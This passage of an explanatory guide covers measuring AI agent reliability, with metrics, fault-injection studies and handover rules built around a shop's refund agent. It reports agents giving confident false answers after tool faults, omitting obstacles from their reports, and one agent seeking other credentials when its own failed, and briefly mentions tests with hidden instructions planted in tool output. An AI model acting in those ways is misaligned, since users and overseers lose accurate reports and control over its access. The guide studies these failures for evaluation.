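pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as a programmer with a set of tests. A customer gets one attempt, and the shop can't discard a payment it has already made, so pass^k is the better guide for refunds.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that runs often aren't independent, in which case $p^k$ is wrong. If the shop makes all eight runs during an hour when the order system is slow, they may fail together. The shop should spread the runs over several days.

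With few runs, putting the observed success rate into $p^k$ also gives an answer that is too high on average. The usual remedy is to make $n$ runs, count the $c$ successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contains only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, this formula estimates pass^8 at 20%, while $0.9^8$ gives 43%. Ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 reliably for one task, but the errors tend to cancel out when averaged over many tasks.

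*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20, the chance of solving a task on all 20 attempts, was 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58%, but second on pass^20, with 47%. An agent with a 58% chance of solving every task would have a pass^20 of almost zero, so most of GPT-6 Astra's successes must come from tasks it nearly always solves. The pass^20 figures are probably a little high, because the study put observed success rates straight into the formula.

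### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, ran the broadest study of agent reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted tau-bench's 26 sound airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and work with files. The study has twelve metrics in four groups:

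| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, altered interfaces and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Three measures of how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | Share of runs that break no rule, severity of the violations |

The protocol calls for five runs of each task. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers, so an agent with normal settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

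GPT-4o reworded each instruction five ways, imitating how people type. One version of a GAIA question reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The altered interfaces had different field names and formats but the same content. For example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. Robustness is the accuracy under the change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1.

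Outcome consistency depends on $\hat{p}_t$, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task $t$, averaged over $T$ tasks:

$$C_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. With many runs, the steady refund agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64.

There are two measures of trajectory consistency. Both compare every pair of runs of the same task:

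$$C_{\text{mix}} = 1 - \text{average JSD} \qquad C_{\text{order}} = 1 - \text{average}\left(\frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of longer run}}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two mixes of actions differ, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Edits are the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy, pays the refund and sends an email. On the next run, it reads the policy before looking up the order. The mix is identical, so $C_{\text{mix}}$ is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so $C_{\text{order}}$ is 0.5.

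Resource consistency compares the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, time or number of calls with its mean $\mu$:

$$C_{\text{resource}} = \exp\left(-\text{average}\,\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)$$

If costs and times typically vary by a third of their mean, the score is 0.72.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety has a separate score, in which violations count 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity:

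$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score high. They treat safety as a limit that good results elsewhere can't offset. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the similar point that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic.

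The average could mislead, as GPT-5.5's results show. On the airline tasks, it broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 0.96. Including that score in the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90 despite these violations. A language model judged the violations, so these figures are approximate. For every model tested, the most common violation was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect refund. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the oldest. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke a rule in 64% of its airline runs.

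### An error in the outcome formula

The preprint of the study used a different formula for outcome consistency. It divided the sample variance of the runs by $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. For $K$ pass-or-fail runs, the sample variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$$

The division therefore gives $K/(K-1)$ whenever the runs disagree, no matter how much. With five runs that is 1.25, which makes the score −0.25, and the code raised negative scores to 0. If all runs agree, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. This means the "consistency" score was the share of tasks on which every run ended the same way.

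Old results confirm this. There are 26 tasks, and in an earlier table on the Princeton website, the outcome scores of all 13 agents are multiples of 1/26. GPT-5.2 (xhigh), for example, scored 0.538, which is 14/26.

Four readers reported the mistake, and the final version of the paper, published at the ICML conference in 2026, has the corrected formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with current results, attributes the problem to the use of the sample variance instead of the population variance. That can't be the whole explanation. Changing only the variance would make the division give exactly 1, and every task with mixed results would still score 0. The researchers also had to replace the denominator with 0.25, the largest variance any pass-or-fail task can have:

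$$1 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{0.25} = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

| Successes in five runs | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, gave for outcome consistency predates the correction.

The new formula can still overstate consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three, although its true consistency is 0. The tracker's airline results seem to come from three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks with three runs each), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five each) gives that percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree and 0.11 otherwise, so the corrected score is still close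 to the share of unanimous tasks. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 matches 21 unanimous tasks out of 26.

### Results by model

These scores come from the tracker's pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and from its GAIA leaderboard:

| Model and release date | Tasks | Accuracy | Outcome | Mix | Order | Resources | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Airline | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
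| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Airline | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Airline | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest accuracy of the 15 models on GAIA but ties for the highest outcome consistency, because it reliably fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest this is because large models can solve a task in more ways. Consistent failure could also explain part of the result. A team should therefore read outcome consistency together with accuracy, or use pass^k, which gives no credit for failing every time.

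The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. Part of this gap comes from how outcome consistency is calculated. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time is more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.

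Rewording the tasks hurt most on GAIA, where GPT-5.2 kept only 73% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage when an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, but can lead an agent on GAIA to start a completely different web search. Changing the interface made little difference to most models.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in software systems, found that a stronger model mainly improved reliability. Two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, each attempted every case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

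Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that reliability may matter less once accuracy is high enough. They think that threshold is 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone in high-stakes work. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families.

### Simple questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but have small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Every model answered each question six times. The researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would get 16 correct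 answers in a row, four for each question in a family.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 60% of families would be entirely correct. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Among the 12 best models, most families with errors had them in only one of the four questions. A shop that repeats one wording of a request 16 times could therefore miss a problem that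 a second wording would reveal.

Longer reasoning raised the 16-answer score mostly on text questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, which is a concern for a refund agent that has to judge from a photograph whether a kettle is cracked.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these are not failure rates for everyday questions. The models also worked without tools and gave a single answer, so the test measures one part of what an agent does.

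### How many runs are enough

An agent that completes the 300 clean runs required for large refunds could still have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 independent runs without a failure is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
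|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The shop has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps testing until the result looks good enough, the confidence level no longer holds.

The runs also have to be independent. Running ten requests 30 times each makes 300 runs, but they can't reveal a problem with an eleventh kind of request. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating the variation between runs of one task from the differences between tasks, because repeating a task reduces uncertainty only about the variation between its runs. If the shop tests the steady agent on 100 requests, the margin of error on its 90% success rate is about 6 points, however often the shop repeats them. With 500 different requests, run once each, the margin is under 3 points.

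The shop therefore needs two test sets. A large set of different requests, drawn at random from its logs and run once each, measures the average success rate. A smaller set, run many times and in several wordings, measures consistency. Five repeats per request are enough to compare agents over a whole set, but too few to show that an agent handles any one request reliably. An agent that succeeds on a request 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 90% or lower on a single request, with 95% confidence, takes 29 runs without a failure.

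### A regression or noise

Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's instructions and tests both versions on the same 400 requests. The old version gets 380 right (95%) and the new one 372 (93%). If the shop treats the results as two separate samples, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so it could be chance. With separate samples, the shop would need about 2,200 requests for each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small.

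Comparing the versions request by request uses the same data better:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 370 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 18 |

The 388 requests on which the versions agree don't help choose between them. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time. The new version is probably worse. Pairing helped here because both versions failed on many of the same requests, but it would add little if their failures were unrelated.

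The average can also stay the same while the agent gets worse at some requests, for example if the new version handles damaged goods better and sale items worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) checks for this by running each task several times under both conditions and testing the difference for each task. If refunds on sale items drop from 10 successes in 10 runs to 4 in 10, two equally good versions would show a gap that large about 1% of the time. Among 100 kinds of request, about one such gap would appear by luck, so the shop should retest before blaming the new instructions.

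Running each task only once can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the same agent with the same model scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same cases. If two agents are compared on one pass each, which one scores higher could depend on which passes were used.

### When a different route is harmless

Agents often vary in how they reach a result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) collected 1,140 runs from six models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87 out of 1, but the arguments they passed to those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. For a refund agent, variation in arguments is more dangerous than variation in tool choice, because the refund amount is an argument.

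An agent can usually vary its permitted lookups between runs without harm, but not the calls that change something, such as charging a card before or after checking the stock. Variation may also be unwelcome because an auditor requires a fixed procedure, or because a run that takes 50 calls instead of five costs more and keeps the customer waiting. For brainstorming, however, Rabanser and colleagues regard different results as an advantage and suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the score.

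Changes in an agent's route can still be an early sign of trouble. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency as a Testable Property* that trajectory measures were far more sensitive than success rates on three benchmarks. Small changes to a task could make an agent's whole strategy break down, even though it had the knowledge to solve the task.

The shop can check its own agent by running the kettle request 30 times and listing only the calls that change something, with their arguments. If 29 runs refund $80 and one refunds $40, the shop has found a fault. If all 30 refund $80 but only half read the policy first, nothing needs fixing.

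## Test what the agent does when its tools fail

The tools worked in all 30 repeats of the kettle request. In live use, the order system can time out, a developer can rename a field, or an old copy of the database can return last month's price. Fault injection means deliberately making a tool fail or return wrong data to see what the agent does next.

An explicit fault returns an error the agent can read, such as "timeout" or "access denied". A silent fault returns a result that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete, so the agent has to compare the result with what it already knows to notice the fault.

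### Building the test

Suppose the shop wants to know what happens when the order lookup leaves out an item. The test harness removes the kettle from one lookup result and leaves every other tool call unchanged. The customer's order now appears to contain only the $40 toaster.

The fault has to hit a call that the agent makes. Kraishan took the target tools from the benchmark's reference solutions, but agents still never made the call in more than a quarter of the trials meant to test a missing tool or a changed interface. The results have to exclude these trials. If an agent succeeds in 50% of runs where the fault fires and 95% of runs where it doesn't, and the fault fires in 71% of runs, counting every run gives a success rate of 63%. Excluding runs introduces a smaller bias, because the agent chose that tool in all the runs that remain. The fairest comparison is with fault-free runs in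 which the agent made the same call.

Timing affects how much harm a fault can do. If the refund tool times out before paying, the agent can try again, but if it times out after paying, a second try may pay the customer twice. Kraishan aimed to place faults about halfway through each task, but 42% of them occurred on the first or second step, so the study provides little evidence about faults late in a long run.

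The tester also decides how long the fault lasts. Retrying is the right response to a brief outage but useless when a tool is permanently unavailable. If every fault disappears after one call, an agent that retries everything will look better than it is. When Mazumder and Lia (2026) added automatic retries to an agent running Llama 3.3 70B in *AgentCheck*, its score on permission errors rose from 3 to 10 out of 10. The retries presumably worked because the test altered only one response. On a real system, retrying rarely fixes a missing permission.

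Most tests should include another way to complete the task, such as a second lookup that returns the full order. Otherwise, every agent fails, and the success rate can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. A few tests should be impossible to complete, so that the right response is to stop and explain why.

The tester also needs to run every request at least twice without tool failures, to learn how often the agent fails or changes its behavior anyway.

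### Four separate scores

A single pass or fail hides what the agent did about the fault. The tester can record separately whether the agent noticed the problem, changed its plan, recovered, and reported the problem to anyone. Here are five possible runs with the missing kettle:

| What the agent does | Noticed | Changed plan | Recovered | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again, refunds $80 and leaves a note about the incomplete record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
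| Remarks that the kettle is missing, looks again, refunds $80 and leaves no note | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remarks in its reasoning that the kettle is missing, then refunds $40 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refunds $80 because the customer mentioned that price | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tells the customer it can't find the kettle and passes the request to staff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The agent that accepted the customer's stated price got the amount right by luck, and might have paid $200 if she had asked for that much. The agent that passed the request to staff didn't complete the refund, but it did no damage.

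### Errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated systems such as a file store or a trading account. The faults were a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a corrupted value. A corrupted value kept its format but had the wrong content, for example a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. After dropping the trials in which the fault never fired, Kraishan had 1,694 left, including 384 clean ones:

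| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Ended in the same state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. The second figure probably overstates how often they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked. If agents report problems at that rate regardless of what the tool returns, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Agents noticed the three explicit faults equally often, even though these call for quite different responses. This suggests that agents react more to the error message than to the content of a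 result.

These figures are rough. With only 24 tasks, the true rate for wrong values could be from 46% to 71%. An agent that noticed something but didn't write about it also counts as not noticing.

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended in exactly the same state as a clean run of the same model on the same task. The agents varied even without tool failures, so two clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. The 59.6% recovery rate after timeouts is just 3.7 points lower, so it doesn't mean that timeouts ruined two runs in five. Compared with clean runs, only the missing tool clearly did harm.

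The 60.4% for corrupted values is also less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only the state of the simulated system. If an agent only reads a wrong value, the error may affect only what it tells the user. But the refund agent copies the price it reads into a payment, so the same fault could cost a customer money.

Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These overall rates combine different types of fault, and corrupted values were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to recover from. Within each type, agents that noticed the fault recovered somewhat more often, although differences between models account for part of this gap.

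### Reasoning models noticed less

Kraishan's six models formed three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before acting, and an ordinary model. The reasoning models noticed the same fault on the same task 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates didn't differ reliably between the two types.

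This may be because deliberation helps an agent think of another route more than it helps the agent check a result, though the evidence is thin. The drop in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. Claude's drop was 6.2 points and depended on the statistical method. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran, which makes the DeepSeek pair hard to compare. The shop therefore has reason to test a reasoning model before assuming that it will be more careful.

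### Partial data and confident false answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* used a more realistic setting, RetryRealistic, with a real file system, databases and a local web server. Four models attempted 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 faulted runs. A grader model compared each final answer with the known correct one. These are the results for each model and for five of the faults:

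| Runs | Confident false answer | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
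| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave a false answer more than three times as often, a difference that a pass rate alone would not have shown.

Partial data caused the most false answers with every model. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% is probably too low, since it includes 101 runs (out of 324) in which the fault never fired or changed nothing. But the published results don't give the rate of false answers in runs without faults, so some of the false answers may be mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

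The paper's explanation is that an agent accepts bad data the first time it appears, without retrying or commenting, and bases its answer on that data. The alternative explanation is that the agent keeps retrying, fills its prompt with misleading results and finally makes something up.

The retry figures mostly reflect the danger of partial data, although they seem to support the paper's explanation. Agents that retried a failing call at most once gave a false answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried at least three times. However, this count covers only calls that visibly failed. A call that returns partial data appears to succeed, so the partial-data runs fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent did. Without them, the group's rate of false answers drops to about 15%. When a tool denied access, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

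A controlled experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because it kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8%, and an explicit denial in 16.0%. So the content of the result affects how often agents answer falsely. It is less certain that the agents failed to notice anything wrong. After partial or malformed results, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, but only 27.8% of those runs ended in a false answer.

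Written reasoning seemed to help. When the researchers removed it, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This is compatible with Kraishan's result on reasoning models, because an ordinary model used in place of a reasoning model can still write a few sentences between calls, while this test removed all written reasoning.

An instruction never to make up values reduced false answers to 13.7% overall but didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction. A reviewer model also reduced false answers overall, but it rarely intervened in runs with partial data because it acted only when an error appeared.

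### Newer models and clearer warnings

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each with a clean version and four faulty ones. If several tools can do the same job, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. For the silent faults, the researchers had a model write results with obvious errors, such as internal contradictions or physically impossible values.

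These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the agent that tools might fail:

| | Fault goes away on retry | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Recovery rates for explicit and silent faults differ by an average of 37 points, even with the warning and the obvious errors. Stopping counted as recovery when there was no other way to complete a task, so the low recovery rates for permanent faults partly reflect agents that continued when they should have stopped.

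The warning did help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of clean tasks. With a silent fault that a retry would have fixed, it completed 6% under the ordinary prompt and 28% with the warning. Under the same conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 7% to 43%. Kraishan tried a milder instruction on two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected, and it made no difference. The ToolMaze warning was more specific. It listed what to check, such as missing fields and implausible values, and told the agent to stop if it couldn't complete a step. The shop could copy this warning, but it would probably gain less if its wrong values are less obvious.

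GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the top two places on ToolMaze, but they also wrote its tasks, which may have helped them. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on clean tasks but only 5 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but this result gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' view that recovery needs its own training.

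AgentCheck lets developers run fault tests on their own agents. It records a clean run, then replays it with one tool response changed, reusing the recorded responses until the agent does something different from the recorded run. The developer can add a fix and rerun the agent against the same fault. Mazumder and Lia tried 120 scenarios on five agents. The best agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 of them. It passed only 29 of the 40 scenarios in which a tool silently returned bad data, compared with 76 of the other 80.

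In one of the bad-data scenarios, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Retries couldn't fix this kind of fault. They raised the weakest agent's score for timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score for stale data went from 4 to 3. A third of the scenarios, 40 in all, are attacks such as hidden instructions in a tool's output, and even the weakest agent passed 38 of them. The total score therefore isn't a good measure of how an agent handles ordinary faults.

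*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) provides 6,800 tasks with preset faults and limits on steps, calls and retries. It counts how many tasks an agent completes within a given number of calls, so endless retrying can't hide a problem. The published results come from three simple rule-based programs, each of which completed 25% of the test tasks. The programs completed about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed interfaces and none of those with authorization failures or rate limits. The benchmark may be useful to the shop, but its results add no evidence about agents because no language model was tested.

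### Why Princeton's fault scores are so high

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults. Their result seems to conflict with the other studies because they measured something different. They injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 20%. These are mostly explicit errors, and an agent can get past many of them by retrying. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of failing, three failures in a row happen less than 1% of the time.

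The robustness score is capped at 1, so it can't rank agents whose accuracy held steady or happened to rise. It also doesn't distinguish a run in which the agent admits failure from one in which it gives a false answer. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice. A high score from this test is good evidence that an agent can handle brief outages, but not that it will question a wrong price.

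### What an accepted fault proves

Suppose the refund tool returns "ok" without paying, and the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way. The agent may never have seen evidence that the refund failed, so its mistake doesn't show that it ignored any.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,191 runs of tau-bench tasks with tool faults. Each model faced faults only on tasks it had first solved without them. The researchers also confirmed that, for each fault, an agent could have found evidence against the false information before relying on it.

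In one fault, an agent tried to change a flight reservation, and the tool returned "success" but changed nothing. Reading the reservation again would have revealed this. In the main set of 141 runs, agents accepted the false confirmation in 101:

| When contrary evidence appeared in the agent's prompt | Runs that accepted the false confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before the agent first relied on the confirmation | 17 |
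| Only afterward | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

All 101 runs support the claim that a false confirmation can spread into what an agent tells its users, but only 17 support the stronger claim that agents disregard contrary evidence.

DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and accepted the false confirmation every time. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the reservation before relying on the confirmation in all 29 of its runs, and accepted the confirmation only once. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number that did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that accepted the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. Getting an agent to check the record before it relies on a confirmation may therefore help more than telling it to be skeptical.

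Another fault gives much stronger evidence that agents fail to use available information. The researchers changed the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same tool result, but agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs.

He et al. also separate preventing an error, later recognizing it, and repairing its effects, which a single "recovery" score would combine. When the evidence arrived late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false confirmation by the end in 26 of 27 runs, but this doesn't show that it had undone anything it did in the meantime. When the evidence arrived early and the agent accepted the confirmation anyway, it still endorsed the confirmation at the end in 14 of 17 runs.

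### Obstacles the agent doesn't mention

Many of the models in these tests are small or old, and even the newest, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, are no longer the strongest available. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these two newer models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

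This finding is about reporting, so it doesn't show whether the newest models are better at noticing silent faults. Failing to report a fault matters even when the result is right. Suppose the refund agent finds that the policy file is missing, assumes an ordinary refund policy, and pays the correct $80. The customer is satisfied, but the shop doesn't learn that its agent is working without a policy, and the agent may mishandle the next unusual request. The shop should therefore check whether the agent reported the fault, even in runs where it recovered.

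Many of the models in these studies are small or old, and even the newest, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, are no longer the strongest available. The published results can't establish how well current models notice or report faults, so the shop has to test the model it plans to use.

### Faults for the refund agent

The shop should run its fault tests on copies of its order, payment and email systems, so that no real money moves. If it tests each fault with 50 different requests and the agent notices the fault in about 60% of them, the margin of error is 14 points, which is precise enough to find the worst problems. The table uses the cracked kettle as its example. The shop should run more tests for any failure in the last column that could move money.

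| Fault | Way out | Good response | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup times out once | Retry | Retries, then refunds $80 | Refunds whatever price the customer mentions |
| Order lookup stays down | None | Explains the delay and passes the request to staff | Promises or pays a refund without seeing the order |
| Order lookup leaves out the kettle once | Second lookup; the $120 total doesn't fit a single $40 item | Looks again, then refunds $80 | Refunds $40 |
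| Order lookup returns another customer's order once | Second lookup; the order number doesn't match | Looks again and reveals nothing | Refunds or describes the other order |
| Policy tool returns last year's policy | None; the date is at the top | Passes the request to staff | Applies the old rules |
| Policy tool returns an empty page once | Retry | Retries and reports the fault | Assumes a typical policy and doesn't mention it |
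| Refund tool renames `amount` to `amount_cents` | The error message gives the new name | Sends 8000 | Sends 80, which refunds 80 cents |
| Refund tool returns "ok" without paying | The order record lists past refunds | Checks the record and reports the missing payment | Emails the customer that the money is on its way |
| Refund tool pays, then times out | The order record lists past refunds | Checks the record before trying again | Pays twice |
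| Email tool rejects every message | None | Leaves a note that the customer hasn't heard about her refund | Claims in its closing message that it emailed her |

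## Decide when the agent should stop, ask or hand over

In several of those fault tests, the right response was to pass the request to staff. An agent sometimes needs to stop even when every tool works, and what it should do next depends on why it stopped.

| Reason to stop | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear | "One of the things I ordered came broken" | Ask the customer which item |
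| The agent is unsure of its answer | The photograph could show a crack or a reflection | Check further, then pass to staff if still unsure |
| The action exceeds the agent's authority | A $320 refund, when the agent's limit is $200 | Always pass to staff |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first two reasons need different responses. Looking up more records won't reveal what a customer meant, and asking customers about things they don't know wastes their time. The kettle's owner can say which item broke, but probably not whether the policy covers sale goods.

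An agent needs approval for any action beyond its authority, however confident it is. This applies to the $320 refund even if the agent is 99.9% sure about it. The harness should enforce the limit so that it still works when the agent is confidently wrong. When its credentials didn't work, the PocketOS agent should have stopped for lack of authority, but it looked for other credentials instead.

### Calibration and discrimination

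To decide when the agent is too unsure to act, the shop needs a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the agent's answer is right. A score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means the stated chances match the results, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting runs into groups with similar confidence. Group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ runs, an average confidence of $\bar{c}_b$ and a success rate of $\bar{y}_b$:

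$$\text{calibration} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

For discrimination, they take every pair of one successful and one failed run and count how often the successful one has the higher confidence:

$$\text{discrimination} = P(c_{\text{success}} > c_{\text{failure}})$$

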